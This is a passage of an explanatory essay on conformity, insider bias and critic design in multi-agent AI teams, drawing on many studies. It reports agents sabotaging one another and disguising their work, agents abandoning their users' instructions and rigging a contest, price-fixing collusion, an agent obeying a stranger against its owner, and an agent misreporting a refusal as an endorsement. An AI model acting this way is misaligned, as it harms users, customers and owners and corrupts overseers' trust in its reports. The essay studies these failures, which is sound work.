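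Human outsiders were an exception, since 11.8% is not reliably different from 13.3%. Training may have taught the models to take people seriously. Or the models may have assumed that the unlabelled participants were human, in which case a human label would have changed nothing. Soffer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

Discounting outsiders made the models more accurate here, because the seven participants were always wrong. It would do harm when outsiders are right, as in one version of the experiment where six insiders gave the wrong answer and one outsider gave the right one. The outsider's correct answer raised the rate at which the models adopted the wrong answer to 21.4%, from 16.7% when all seven participants were insiders and wrong. When the correct answer came from an insider instead, the rate barely changed, at 16.4%.

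People react differently to a lone supporter of the truth. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, which had no group labels, one correct ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. It is unclear why an outsider's support increases conformity in models. Perhaps one foreign label in a list of familiar ones makes the boundary between the groups more noticeable. The effect was smallest when the groups were AI and human, so a human critic may provoke it less than an agent from another company would.

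Most of these effects shrank when Soffer and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering. The models then followed seven wrong insiders 8.1% of the time and seven wrong outsiders 5.6% of the time, and neither rate differed reliably from the 6.7% without labels. The lone outsider no longer made the models significantly more likely to be wrong. An agent that reasons before it acts will probably discount outsiders less than the figures for quick answers suggest. But operators sometimes limit reasoning to save money, which could bring the bias back.

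*Truth or Tribe* (2026) has agents choose between a peer with a similar personality and one with a different one. According to Soffer and colleagues, it found that agents more often adopted wrong answers from similar peers. If so, a team could discount an outsider even when no one has named the groups.

Nobody praised anybody in Soffer's experiment. The participants were scripts that gave one letter each, and the models saw them only once.

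Agents in real use can also make the opposite mistake and give strangers too much influence. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break agents that had their own email accounts and chat channels. Several agents obeyed people who had no authority over them. One researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but she kept pressing. With her approval, it finally reset its own email client and lost access to its mail, which harmed its owner.

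The researcher could write to Ash repeatedly, so her wishes were always in its context. The coordinator has no chance to write to the agents before the team's first email arrives. Being able to reply may protect a stranger more than any change in how agents weigh strangers' opinions, though the Ash case shows that people can also use replies to manipulate agents.

### AI reviewers and human reviewers

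Scientific peer review lets researchers compare AI panels with people on real work. In *Second Opinions or Echoes*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different companies review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, and compared the results with the original human reviews.

Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' did. Together they added much less than eight people would have. The full panel predicted human scores only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models tended to err in the same direction. A standard formula shows how shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If *n* reviewers are equally good and their errors have an average correlation *r*, they are worth

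*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent reviewers. With eight reviewers, a correlation of 0.24 gives about 3.0 and a correlation of 0.33 gives about 2.4. (This treats the human reviewers' errors as independent, which they are not entirely. Wei and colleagues found the models' errors two to four times as correlated as people's.)

The panel also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human ratings. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

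Human reviewers are an imperfect standard, though. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that one person's rating of a paper had a correlation of only 0.25 with the average rating of two others, while twenty AI models had a median correlation of 0.35 with the same averages. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. The main count of missed weaknesses also gives a model no credit for a problem that only it noticed. Ratings that stay far from human ratings are therefore not necessarily wrong. But if the models had learned something true from their discussion, their ratings would probably have moved at least a little towards those of people who had read the same papers.

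People converge in discussion too. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites earlier findings that human reviewers seldom change their scores, but tend to move them towards their co-reviewers' scores when they do. It also cites simulated American grant panels in which members of the same panel agreed more after discussion, while different panels agreed less with one another. Each panel apparently settled on its own view, as one would expect if members were adjusting to one another and not to the quality of the proposals.

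AI reviewers disagree a lot, and this disagreement could be lost in this way. The six reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) worked separately and gave the same 150 papers very different ratings. One reviewer's ratings averaged 8.43, close to acceptance, and another's averaged 3.95, near rejection. The correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66.

The models on the panel were reading one another's reviews, so none of this shows that AI reviewers look down on human ones. Another part of Wei's study suggests that AI systems do take human reviews into account when given them. Nine models each decided whether to accept a paper, using either AI reviews or the original human reviews. According to Newsroom America, all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers after reading AI reviews and on 5.8% after reading human ones. The comparison favours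 the human reviews, since the conferences had based their decisions on them. Still, the result fits a simple explanation, that the panel failed because its models never saw the missing objections.

### Leaving people out

Agents can treat others badly even when they have no team to be loyal to. In its August 2026 research on groups of agents, Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model the same server program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others, and each soon found that somebody kept undoing its work.

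Every model Anthropic tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own work as a rival's. They had exchanged no compliments and didn't yet know who they were dealing with. The other agents were only following instructions, so the suspicion was wrong, though understandable given what was happening to their work.

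98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. Agents reached truces when they worked out that the others had conflicting orders. Many then removed their malicious code, apologized and asked a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly".

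Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour partly to the older models repeatedly failing to consider what the others wanted. This is similar to forgetting about the coordinator, except that these agents were constantly reminded that someone else was there, which an unanswered email doesn't do.

Some of the truces left out the agents' own users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a speed contest between the languages, and the losers accepted the result, abandoning their users' instructions. One agent had looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but favour its language. The agents were treating one another much better by then, but the losing agents' users had no say in the contest.

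Cooperation harmed outsiders more clearly in Anthropic's pricing game, in which three to eight agents sold the same product and each tried to maximize its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and one wrote that it was "happy to coordinate who covers which niches". Customers would pay more as a result. Friendly messages were not necessary for this coordination, since agents without any channel still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The goal also gave the agents no reason to care about customers. The game therefore shows what happens when instructions omit a group of people, but it is weak evidence about whether agents would have considered that group unprompted.

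A more direct test would give agents a reason to contact strangers and record whether their plans mention the strangers' time. Half of the agents would also receive a neutral reminder to consider how the recipient might feel. Suppose the agents sent 80 of 100 possible emails without the reminder and 20 with it. The difference of 60 would be mostly due to forgetting, because the reminder contains no facts about the recipients. If the agents instead sent 75 with the reminder, and their plans mentioned the recipients' time, they would be undervaluing that time or overestimating their welcome. The Village agents wrote a sensible guide to consent after people complained, so they evidently knew the norm, and a reminder might well have been enough for them.

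### Affirmation and prejudice

In people, affirmation can reduce prejudice against outsiders. Steven Fein and Steven Spencer (1997), in *Prejudice as Self-Image Maintenance*, had some students affirm themselves by writing about a value important to them. All the students then rated a job applicant, and only those who had not affirmed themselves rated her lower if she appeared to be Jewish. In another experiment, students who believed they had done badly on an intelligence test rated a Jewish woman lower, and doing so was associated with a recovery in their self-esteem.

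Fein and Spencer concluded that people sometimes look down on others to repair their self-image, and that affirmation removes the need to. Similarly, Turner and colleagues found that threatened groups made better decisions once they had an excuse for failure. Fein and Spencer's conclusion contradicts the simplest form of the claim about agents, that feeling good about oneself leads to contempt for outsiders.

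The comparison has limits. The students affirmed themselves privately, on a subject unrelated to the applicant, whereas a teammate who writes "Brilliant email, she'll love it" is praising the plan that could harm the outsider. Agents may also have no self-image for affirmation to repair. And the experiments measured how students rated a person in front of them, so they provide little evidence about whether affirmed people forget those who are absent.

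Chen's set-up could test more directly whether praise makes agents favour insiders. Researchers could write histories in which members exchange compliments instead of points, then ask each agent to divide points between an insider and a stranger from the other group. In some histories the members would compliment only insiders, and in others they would compliment both groups equally. If praise itself makes agents neglect outsiders, both kinds of history should increase favouritism, whereas if agents copy how their teammates treat outsiders, only the first kind should.

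## Assigned dissent

If agreement makes a team too sure of its plan, one remedy is to assign a member to disagree. In experiments with people, a devil's advocate generally leads to better judgments than having no critic, but someone who sincerely disagrees helps more. Telling language model agents to be contrary has improved their answers very little. A critic is more likely to help if its instructions name the people the plan could harm.

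### What the dissenter does

The Catholic Church created the role of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. In a modern group, the devil's advocate argues against the group's preferred plan and doesn't have to suggest another. In dialectical inquiry, which dates from a 1969 study by Richard Mason, someone also argues for an opposing plan. A critic agent is a language model that reviews the work of other agents and may or may not have the power to block it.

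| Form | What the dissenter sees | When it speaks | What the group does with the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The preferred plan and the reasons for it | Once the group has a preference | Answers it or changes the plan |
| Dialectical inquiry | The same facts and the plan to oppose | Before the group chooses | Compares two plans and their assumptions |
| Critic without power to block | A draft or another agent's answer | After each draft | May ignore it |
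| Critic with power to block | The same | Before the team acts | Must satisfy the critic or get a supervisor to overrule it |

Developers give critics different instructions. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026), an advocate lists an essay's strengths, and a skeptic reads the essay and that list, then argues only for weaknesses. In *The Confident Liar* (2026), an auditor responds to another agent's argument, and a third agent reads the whole exchange, including the auditor's full objection.

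Assigned dissent can also get lost before it reaches the judge. The critics in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) look for flaws in an opponent's answer but are allowed to output only an improved answer. The judge then picks between two answers without reading the critic's reasons for objecting.

Some "devil's advocates" really practise dialectical inquiry. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes instructions for a model that helps people choose a job applicant. The model must state the group's current consensus, pick a rival candidate and argue for that person in at most 75 words, without inventing facts. For a team planning an email, the equivalent would be to argue for not contacting the recipient.

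### Sincere and assigned dissent in people

De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of devil's advocacy as finding that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both techniques had also outperformed approaches in which a group relies on expert advice without built-in conflict.

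Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, found that groups using either technique produced better recommendations than their average member would have alone. That is a fairly weak test, since a group can pass it and still do worse than its best member.

The evidence is less clear on which technique works better. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that laboratory experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while studies inside organizations supported dialectical inquiry. Only the organizational studies involved managers. Companies whose managers are willing to argue through two opposing plans may already make better decisions than most, which might explain some of the support for dialectical inquiry.

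Most of this research compares assigned dissent with no dissent. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned dissent with sincere dissent in two experiments published in 2001. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the experiments in the first person.

In one experiment, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. The messages they read from the other members were scripted. In some groups, one scripted member argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same either way. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

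Participants who had faced sincere dissent had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in defence of their original position. Nemeth concluded that the technique seems to have the opposite of its intended effect. This conclusion goes a little too far because it rests on a comparison with sincere dissent. A devil's advocate may leave people more convinced of their position than a sincere opponent would, but no more convinced than if nobody had objected.

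The other experiment measured how many solutions participants found to a management problem after eight rounds of discussion, and how good the solutions were. An accomplice of the experimenters always typed the same objections, either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate. When she was a devil's advocate, the group believed that she privately agreed with her assigned position, believed that she disagreed with it, or did not know what she believed. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. Even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed her position, the benefit disappeared because someone had asked her to argue it.

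Nemeth's explanation is that role-play shows no courage, and that people see little point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a part. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, adds that an appointed advocate gains little by pressing the case and therefore often gives up early.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found that sincere disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Confidence helped to explain the results, which fits the worry that a team too sure of its plan stops checking it.

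Sincere disagreement can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In the hiring experiment described earlier, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members disagreed at first chose the right candidate more often, even when no member had initially preferred that candidate.

The two kinds of dissent may work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two options, to see whether they would keep backing a losing one. Groups with both sincere disagreement and a devil's advocate were less likely to do so. This seems to conflict with Nemeth's finding that sincere dissent is less effective when the dissenter has been assigned the role. The results may differ because Nemeth's participants faced a single dissenter, whom the assignment made less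 credible, while Greitemeyer's groups disagreed before anyone received a role. The role may simply have made it easier for them to keep arguing.

Nemeth's participants knew that the devil's advocate was following orders. In an agent team, the order can be given only in the critic's instructions, which its teammates don't see. This is useful because the teammates might then treat the objections as sincere, but they might also give too much weight to bad objections that the critic raised only because it had to. Researchers could measure both effects by sending agents the same scripted objection with and without a note that the sender had been told to disagree.

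### Models as devil's advocates for people

Researchers have also given the role to language models in human groups. In 2024 Chiang and colleagues had models challenge either the group's majority or the advice the group had received from another AI system. They found some evidence that challenging the AI's advice helped groups rely on it more appropriately.

Later projects focused on people whose opinions carry little weight. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes an AI devil's advocate to make group decisions more inclusive. In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), junior group members said they felt less isolated when a model also objected. "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion," one recalled. Senior members found the model less useful over time. The paper suggests that moderate challenge could improve decisions and keep people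 willing to use the tool, while too much could overload them and worsen the mood of the discussion. The interviews show how people felt about the model, which may not reflect whether it improved their decisions. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) continues this work with two strategies, counterargument and mediation.

Sharing more information does not guarantee that a group will choose better. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) had 281 groups of five people choose a host city for a sporting event. The best city had six more good facts than bad ones and the runner-up had two more, but each member received a selection of facts that made the runner-up look best. In 70 groups, GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds to draw out quiet members and keep track of pros and cons. Those groups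 shared more information than groups without help, but their decisions were not significantly better. Human facilitators did not significantly improve decisions either.

GPT-4o was not arguing against anyone in that experiment, so a devil's advocate might have done better. But the result fits a distinction that Mansuri and colleagues draw between whether an agent team shares enough evidence and whether it then answers correctly. The team's accuracy is roughly the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second. If a critic raises the first chance from 40% to 60%, but the team uses the evidence properly only one time in ten, its accuracy rises from 4% to 6%.

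### Contrary personalities in debates between models

The experiment by Yao and colleagues described earlier is the most systematic test of contrary agents. They instructed each debater to be more or less agreeable, and tried 45 combinations of settings for two copies of one model and 81 for a pair of different models. The table shows accuracy on common-sense questions.

| Debaters | No personality instructions | Worst combination | Best combination | Better model alone |
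|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen | 83.62% | 81.98% | 83.87% | 85.50% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.00% | 78.95% | 82.06% | 85.50% |

For two copies of Qwen, the best combination gained a quarter of a percentage point over ordinary instructions, or three more right answers on a test of about 1,200 questions. The mixed pair gained about 13 more right answers. Luck probably inflated even these gains, because trying dozens of combinations and reporting the best will show some improvement by chance.

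Yao and colleagues recommend mixing agreeable and contrary debaters, because a debate also needs someone willing to accept a better answer. But their pair of two different models did best when both were contrary. The differences were small, so neither combination is a reliable way to set up a team.

Adding a judge helped much more than changing the debaters' personalities. When a third agent read the debate and picked the answer, accuracy rose to 86.65% for the two copies of Qwen and 86.49% for the mixed pair, slightly better than one model working alone. Who resolves a disagreement may therefore matter more than how fiercely the agents disagree.

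Critics also cost money, because each one has to read the work and write a reply. They should be compared with an author that spends the same effort rethinking its own answer. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* makes a similar comparison, giving single agents and multi-agent systems the same amount of text to think with. The single agents did better on questions that take several steps. Bertalanič and Fortuna's self-correcting agents also beat debating ones. Both results concern questions with known answers, though, and an author rethinking its email to a stranger may still fail to consider her, however much text it uses.

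### How critics can fail

A critic assigned to dissent might give in, and no experiment seems to have recorded when such agents stop dissenting, but related results suggest that clear orders make a difference. In Mansuri and colleagues' experiment, agents hid their disagreement less when told to value lone dissent. The reasoning models still did not dissent enough to reliably overturn a wrong majority, because their private answers kept moving to the majority's side. By contrast, the debaters that Prasad and Nguyen assigned to a side became surer of winning as the debate went on, so an agent with a position to defend may be more likely to become stubborn than to give in.

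Developers often write this firmness into the role. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), an auditor must keep its answer "unless you find a genuine logical error in your own reasoning", while another agent is told that confident-sounding arguments can sway it. Any difference in how the two behave in a debate may therefore come from their instructions. The auditor's rule also makes it less likely to change its answer when that answer is wrong.

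A critic might instead object to everything. *RedDebate* (2025) instructs a "Devil Agent" to dispute its targets' answers whether or not they are correct, and to raise even minor or speculative flaws. Its objections may contain useful arguments, but the fact that it objects is not evidence that an answer is wrong, because it would have objected anyway.

How much harm false objections do depends on how good the original work was. Suppose an author is right with probability *q*. A critic then gets it to correct a share *f* of its wrong answers and to abandon a share *s* of its right ones. The critic improves accuracy only if

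(1 − *q*)*f* > *qs*

If the author is right 85% of the time and the critic fixes 40% of the errors, the critic lowers overall accuracy once it spoils more than about 7% of the right answers. If the author is right half the time, that threshold rises to 40%. A critic that helped a weak model may therefore harm a stronger one.

Adding dissent can make a team less accurate on some tasks. On a set of questions that take several steps to answer, Mansuri and colleagues found that agents who met open disagreement switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right. Each agent had evidence for only one of the steps, which gave it little basis for judging an objection.

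The critic may also share the author's blind spots. If it is a copy of the same model reading the same messages, it can search hard for flaws and still miss the most important one. A critic model from another company should help, but perhaps not enough. The eight AI reviewers described earlier came from different companies, and together they still missed at least a third of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

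How many problems a critic finds could also depend on what it reads. If praise makes agents less careful, a critic given only the plan and the facts should find more problems than one that reads the whole group chat, including its teammates' congratulations, and the difference would be easy to measure.

A critic that can block the team's work has more influence but creates other problems. In the study by Agachan and colleagues, a manager that could send reports back made them more hesitant and less useful. The shop's chief executive could refuse requests but seldom did.

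### Reviewing fifty emails

Suppose the volunteer-scheduling team plans to email 50 strangers, of whom 30 would welcome the message and 20 would not. As before, a welcome email counts as +1 and an unwelcome one as −4, so emailing all 50 gives 30 − 80 = −50.

The team asks a critic to "find flaws in this plan". The critic reports that the draft email's subject line is vague, its second paragraph is too long and nobody has planned a follow-up. The team addresses these fair points and sends 50 better emails, perhaps winning over three more recipients. Nobody, including the critic, has asked whether the team should write to these people at all.

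The team could give a different instruction: "For each recipient, argue the objection this person is most likely to make, and cite your evidence." This gives the critic a reason to look at the food bank's website, where it finds the request that suppliers not write. The team must then answer each objection with evidence of its own, not a reassurance like "She'll love it," or drop the email.

The table compares possible results, using invented numbers.

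| Critic | Welcome emails sent | Unwelcome emails sent | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | −50 |
| Looks for flaws in the plan | 33 | 17 | −35 |
| Argues each recipient's objection | 24 | 4 | +8 |
| Does the same but misses more objections | 24 | 10 | −16 |
| Blocks every email | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The critic that argues for each recipient wrongly stops six welcome emails, but the team still gains overall. If the critic shares the author's blind spots and lets ten unwelcome emails through, the plan loses value again. Blocking every email beats three of the other four results, so a useless critic that did this would look excellent if an evaluation counted only prevented complaints. The evaluation also has to count the welcome emails that the critic stopped.

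Fifty separate objections take more work than one general review, and no experiment seems to have compared the two instructions. *Creating contrarian teams* offers some support for the idea behind the more specific one, since it recommends assigning members to represent different knowledge or perspectives rather than appointing an artificial dissenter. The more specific instruction also addresses all three errors in the food bank example, because it makes the team consider the recipient, give some weight to her time and find evidence about whether she wants the email.

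Assigned dissent might have changed the email to Rob Pike, because a critic told to find his most likely objection would have had to look for his opinion of AI. But the critic would still have been guessing, and a model can invent a stranger's objections as easily as their enthusiasm. For some recipients, then, the team would do better to ask someone who knows them.

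## Independent judgments, outside voices and limits on action

Instead of adding a critic to the team's conversation, designers can change what each agent reads before it answers, who approves a plan, and how many emails the software will send. Experiments most support collecting private answers before agents see one another's. Limits on sending emails reduce the harm whether it comes from praise, a badly worded goal or one careless agent.

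### Private answers first

To keep agents from copying one another, the scaffold collects each agent's answer, reasons and sources separately and saves them before any agent reads another's. For the food bank email, each agent would privately estimate how likely the email was to be welcome. The supervisor could then see how much the agents had disagreed before they talked.

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how quickly discussion hides such disagreement. Seven models from seven companies judged whether 600 pieces of code were correct, first alone and then over three rounds in which they read one another's verdicts and reasons. Shu tracked the 291 pieces, mostly easier ones, on which every model gave a readable verdict throughout. The models were unanimous on 39.5% of these at first and on 95.2% after one round. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. All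 22 of the majority's wrong verdicts at the end were unanimous.

A split vote was only a weak sign that the panel was wrong. Shu emphasizes that two-thirds of the panel's original errors came with a split vote, but about 60% of all votes were split. The majority was wrong on about 9% of the split votes and 7% of the unanimous ones. Close votes were much more informative. Across all 600 pieces, the majority was right on 65.3% of the 4–3 votes and 85.5% of the others. A team with few reviewers should therefore have them check the near-ties rather than every split vote.

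The check also has to come early. Shu replaced one model's vote with the result of running the code on a fifth of its tests. One vote can change a seven-member majority only when the vote is 4–3. Before discussion, the replacement could correct the verdict on two pieces of code. After one round of discussion, it changed no verdicts. An outsider's objection that counted as one vote among seven would also have no effect on a team that had already agreed. It would need to come before the team agreed, or have the power to stop the plan.

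Peer pressure explains only part of this convergence. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without seeing each other's answers, unanimity rose about 80% as much as it did in a full debate. Rethinking alone can still improve answers, as it did for Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents. A team can use the revised answers to make its decision and the first answers to judge how uncertain that decision is.

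A scaffold has to withhold peers' messages while agents form their own judgments, because asking agents to think before they read is not enough. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) includes a prompt that tells each agent to rework the problem "BEFORE reading peers", but the peers' answers appear above that instruction in the same prompt. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied agents that changed their answers after reading teammates' messages, and made them answer before they had written any reasoning. In three small models, 48.5% to 65.4% of the changed answers were already in place at that point, compared with 12.6% to 35.4% when agents rethought alone.

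Batra and colleagues found that debate among three copies of a model was only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a simple vote on their first answers. Debate also led to unanimous wrong answers more often, by 3.1 to 7.4 points, than having each copy rethink its answer alone. After twelve rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters by the formula used earlier for AI reviewers, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three agents that rethought alone.

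The larger drawback is that agents who never talk can't combine facts that only one of them knows. *AgentFugue* (2026) found that every model in a mixed team did better on long search tasks with a shared store of notes than alone. A reasonable order is to collect private answers, share the evidence but not the answers, and then collect private answers again.

### Hiding names and cutting links

Group labels can make agents follow insiders and discount outsiders, so hiding who wrote a message might help. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested a simple version of this by removing the labels that normally tell an agent which answer is its own and which is a peer's. If both answers come from copies of one model, neither deserves more trust, so the agent should adopt the peer's answer about as often as it keeps its own. On medical questions with the labels, Qwen2.5 32B adopted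 the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without the labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%.

Hiding the labels also made the model abandon right answers for a peer's wrong ones 64.3% less often, but it made the model correct its own wrong answers 14.9% less often.

Choi and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B favoured its peers, but Batra and colleagues found the opposite bias in the same model. When they labelled a teammate's text as the agent's own, the odds that the agent preferred that text's answer almost tripled. The difference may come from the method, since Batra and colleagues measured the model's preference before it could reason. Removing the labels should help with either bias.

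Anonymity does not stop conformity, though. The verdicts in Shu's study were anonymous, yet when a model changed its verdict, it moved towards the majority 96.3% of the time.

Hiding names also discards useful information about who is reliable. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, gave small models the past answers of two peers, one always right and one always wrong. The models made little use of this record until they had to assess each peer before seeing the new question. With that step, a Qwen model's accuracy on programming problems rose from 50.0% to 75.7%. Real teammates rarely differ so clearly, but a scaffold could still hide an agent's name and team while showing, for example, that it was right on 14 of its last 20 emails.

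Designers can also limit which agents read each other. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) measures how connected the agents are by density, the share of possible links that exist. Six agents have 15 possible links. A ring, in which each agent reads only its two neighbours, uses 6 of them, for a density of 0.4. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), fewer links can preserve or even improve performance at a much lower cost.

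Having each agent read fewer teammates' answers does little to prevent conformity. When Bertalanič and Fortuna cut the number of teammates each Qwen copy read from nine to two, the copies still gave the previous round's most common answer to arithmetic problems 69.4% of the time, down from 73.4%. They never became more accurate than copies that worked alone. Fewer links also slow the spread of facts. In a ring of six, news that the food bank has posted a request on its website for suppliers not to write would take three rounds to reach the agent on the far side, which might have sent the email by then.

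### Different models with similar mistakes

Using models from different developers should reduce shared mistakes. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that a team of different models scored higher on a formal logic test than an equally large team built from the best single model. But the models' errors still overlap heavily.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges, and an average panel of five was equivalent to 1.96. Kohli estimates that ten people would have been equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the set of questions. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

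Models' errors were correlated almost as strongly across developers (about 0.39 on average) as within the same developer (about 0.44), and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a larger gap between same-developer and cross-developer pairs, but also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Choosing the best model from each company may therefore produce a team whose members make many of the same mistakes.

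Forecasting is closer to the team's problem of predicting a stranger's reaction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

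Designers could choose models by how little their past errors overlap. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) found that this worked better than choosing by quality alone. To use this method for outreach, designers would need a record of which earlier emails people had welcomed.

Discussion can also erase the initial differences between models in a mixed team. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, gave teams optimization problems that a program could score from 0 to 1. Compared with working independently, debating raised the average score of same-model teams by 0.012 and lowered that of mixed teams by 0.078. Mixed teams did better when the models made their proposals separately and a final step compared them.

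That final step needs a good judge. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues that mixing models helps only when the team is good enough at choosing among their answers. Ann and colleagues had a program to score each proposal, but no program can score how a stranger will feel about an email.

### Neutral messages and a separate approver

To keep praise out of agents' contexts, the scaffold could replace free-form messages with a short form. "Brilliant email, she'll love it" would have to become something like this:

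| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The coordinator will welcome the email |
| Evidence | She relies on volunteers, and the program is free |
| Failed or missing checks | Nobody has read the food bank's contact page |
| Unknown | Whether she already has similar software |

Unlike a filter that simply deletes compliments, the form keeps the problem behind a "Good catch" in front of the whole team.

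How much the form would help depends on how much of the harm comes from praise rather than agreement. A bad argument in neutral language can still persuade. In one of the models that Batra and colleagues tested, a teammate's reasoning moved the agent's preference about twice as far as the answer alone did. Agents can also fill in the form with irrelevant evidence, like the Village agents' careful checks that each email had been sent. Having a second model rewrite the messages adds expense and may remove a useful doubt along with the flattery.

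The approver should receive the form, the draft and the sources, but not the chat, so that the team's enthusiasm cannot influence it. The arbiter in Mao and colleagues' experiment read the whole debate and sided with two confident agents every time the other three hedged. Without the chat, the approver may block a good email because it lacks context. It also needs to look up sources for itself, because otherwise it sees only the facts that the team selected.

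### Speaking for absent people

A team that has forgotten someone may need a representative to speak for that person. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, tried adding such a representative to a three-day assembly of 19 students on making their campus more sustainable. Most of the students already cared about the environment, and university staff and local businesses had no seats.

The students talked in groups of four or five for half an hour while a tool transcribed the discussion. GPT-4o then invented three people whom the proposals might affect, such as the owner of a small business, and wrote what each would dispute or find missing. The groups spent another half hour discussing these objections. The tool chose these people itself, which is useful when a group has not noticed that anyone is missing.

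The students gave the tool an average of 6.16, apparently out of 7, for prompting discussion of missing perspectives, and 5.61 for usefulness. Some groups adopted its questions about costs to small businesses, but the students rejected most of its questions, and some found them too general. The students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, though they had taken part in other discussions that day. Without a control group, Fulay and Roy could not tell whether the tool caused the change or whether ordinary role-play would have worked as well.

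They also did not ask real business owners or staff whether the characters represented them fairly. One student warned that the tool could "stifle diverse voices" by becoming a poor substitute for inviting people. The danger is greater in an agent team, where the model that wrote the email might also invent a coordinator who welcomes it. A simulated coordinator should therefore be allowed to raise objections but never to consent for the real one.

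Real replies are better evidence. The scaffold should deliver each one, word for word, to every agent and to the approver before the next email goes out. In the Village, one agent summarized Heifer's refusal as an endorsement, and its teammates repeated it. The software should record an unanswered email as "no reply" and never as a success.

### Consent, review and caps

The strictest limit is to contact only people who have agreed to it, much like the rule the Village adopted after its kindness emails. Asking for permission by email would itself be an unsolicited email, so consent has to come some other way, such as a request on a public page or an introduction from someone who knows the person. Under this limit, the team never reaches people who would have been glad of its help but didn't know it existed.

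A person can instead review each message before it is sent. The reviewer needs to see the recipient and the reason for writing as well as the text, because a polite, accurate email can still be unwelcome. Reviewers can also fall behind. One danger of agent systems listed in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is that oversight becomes saturated faster than people can intervene. At three minutes each, 50 emails take two and a half hours to review, and a busy reviewer may start to skim.

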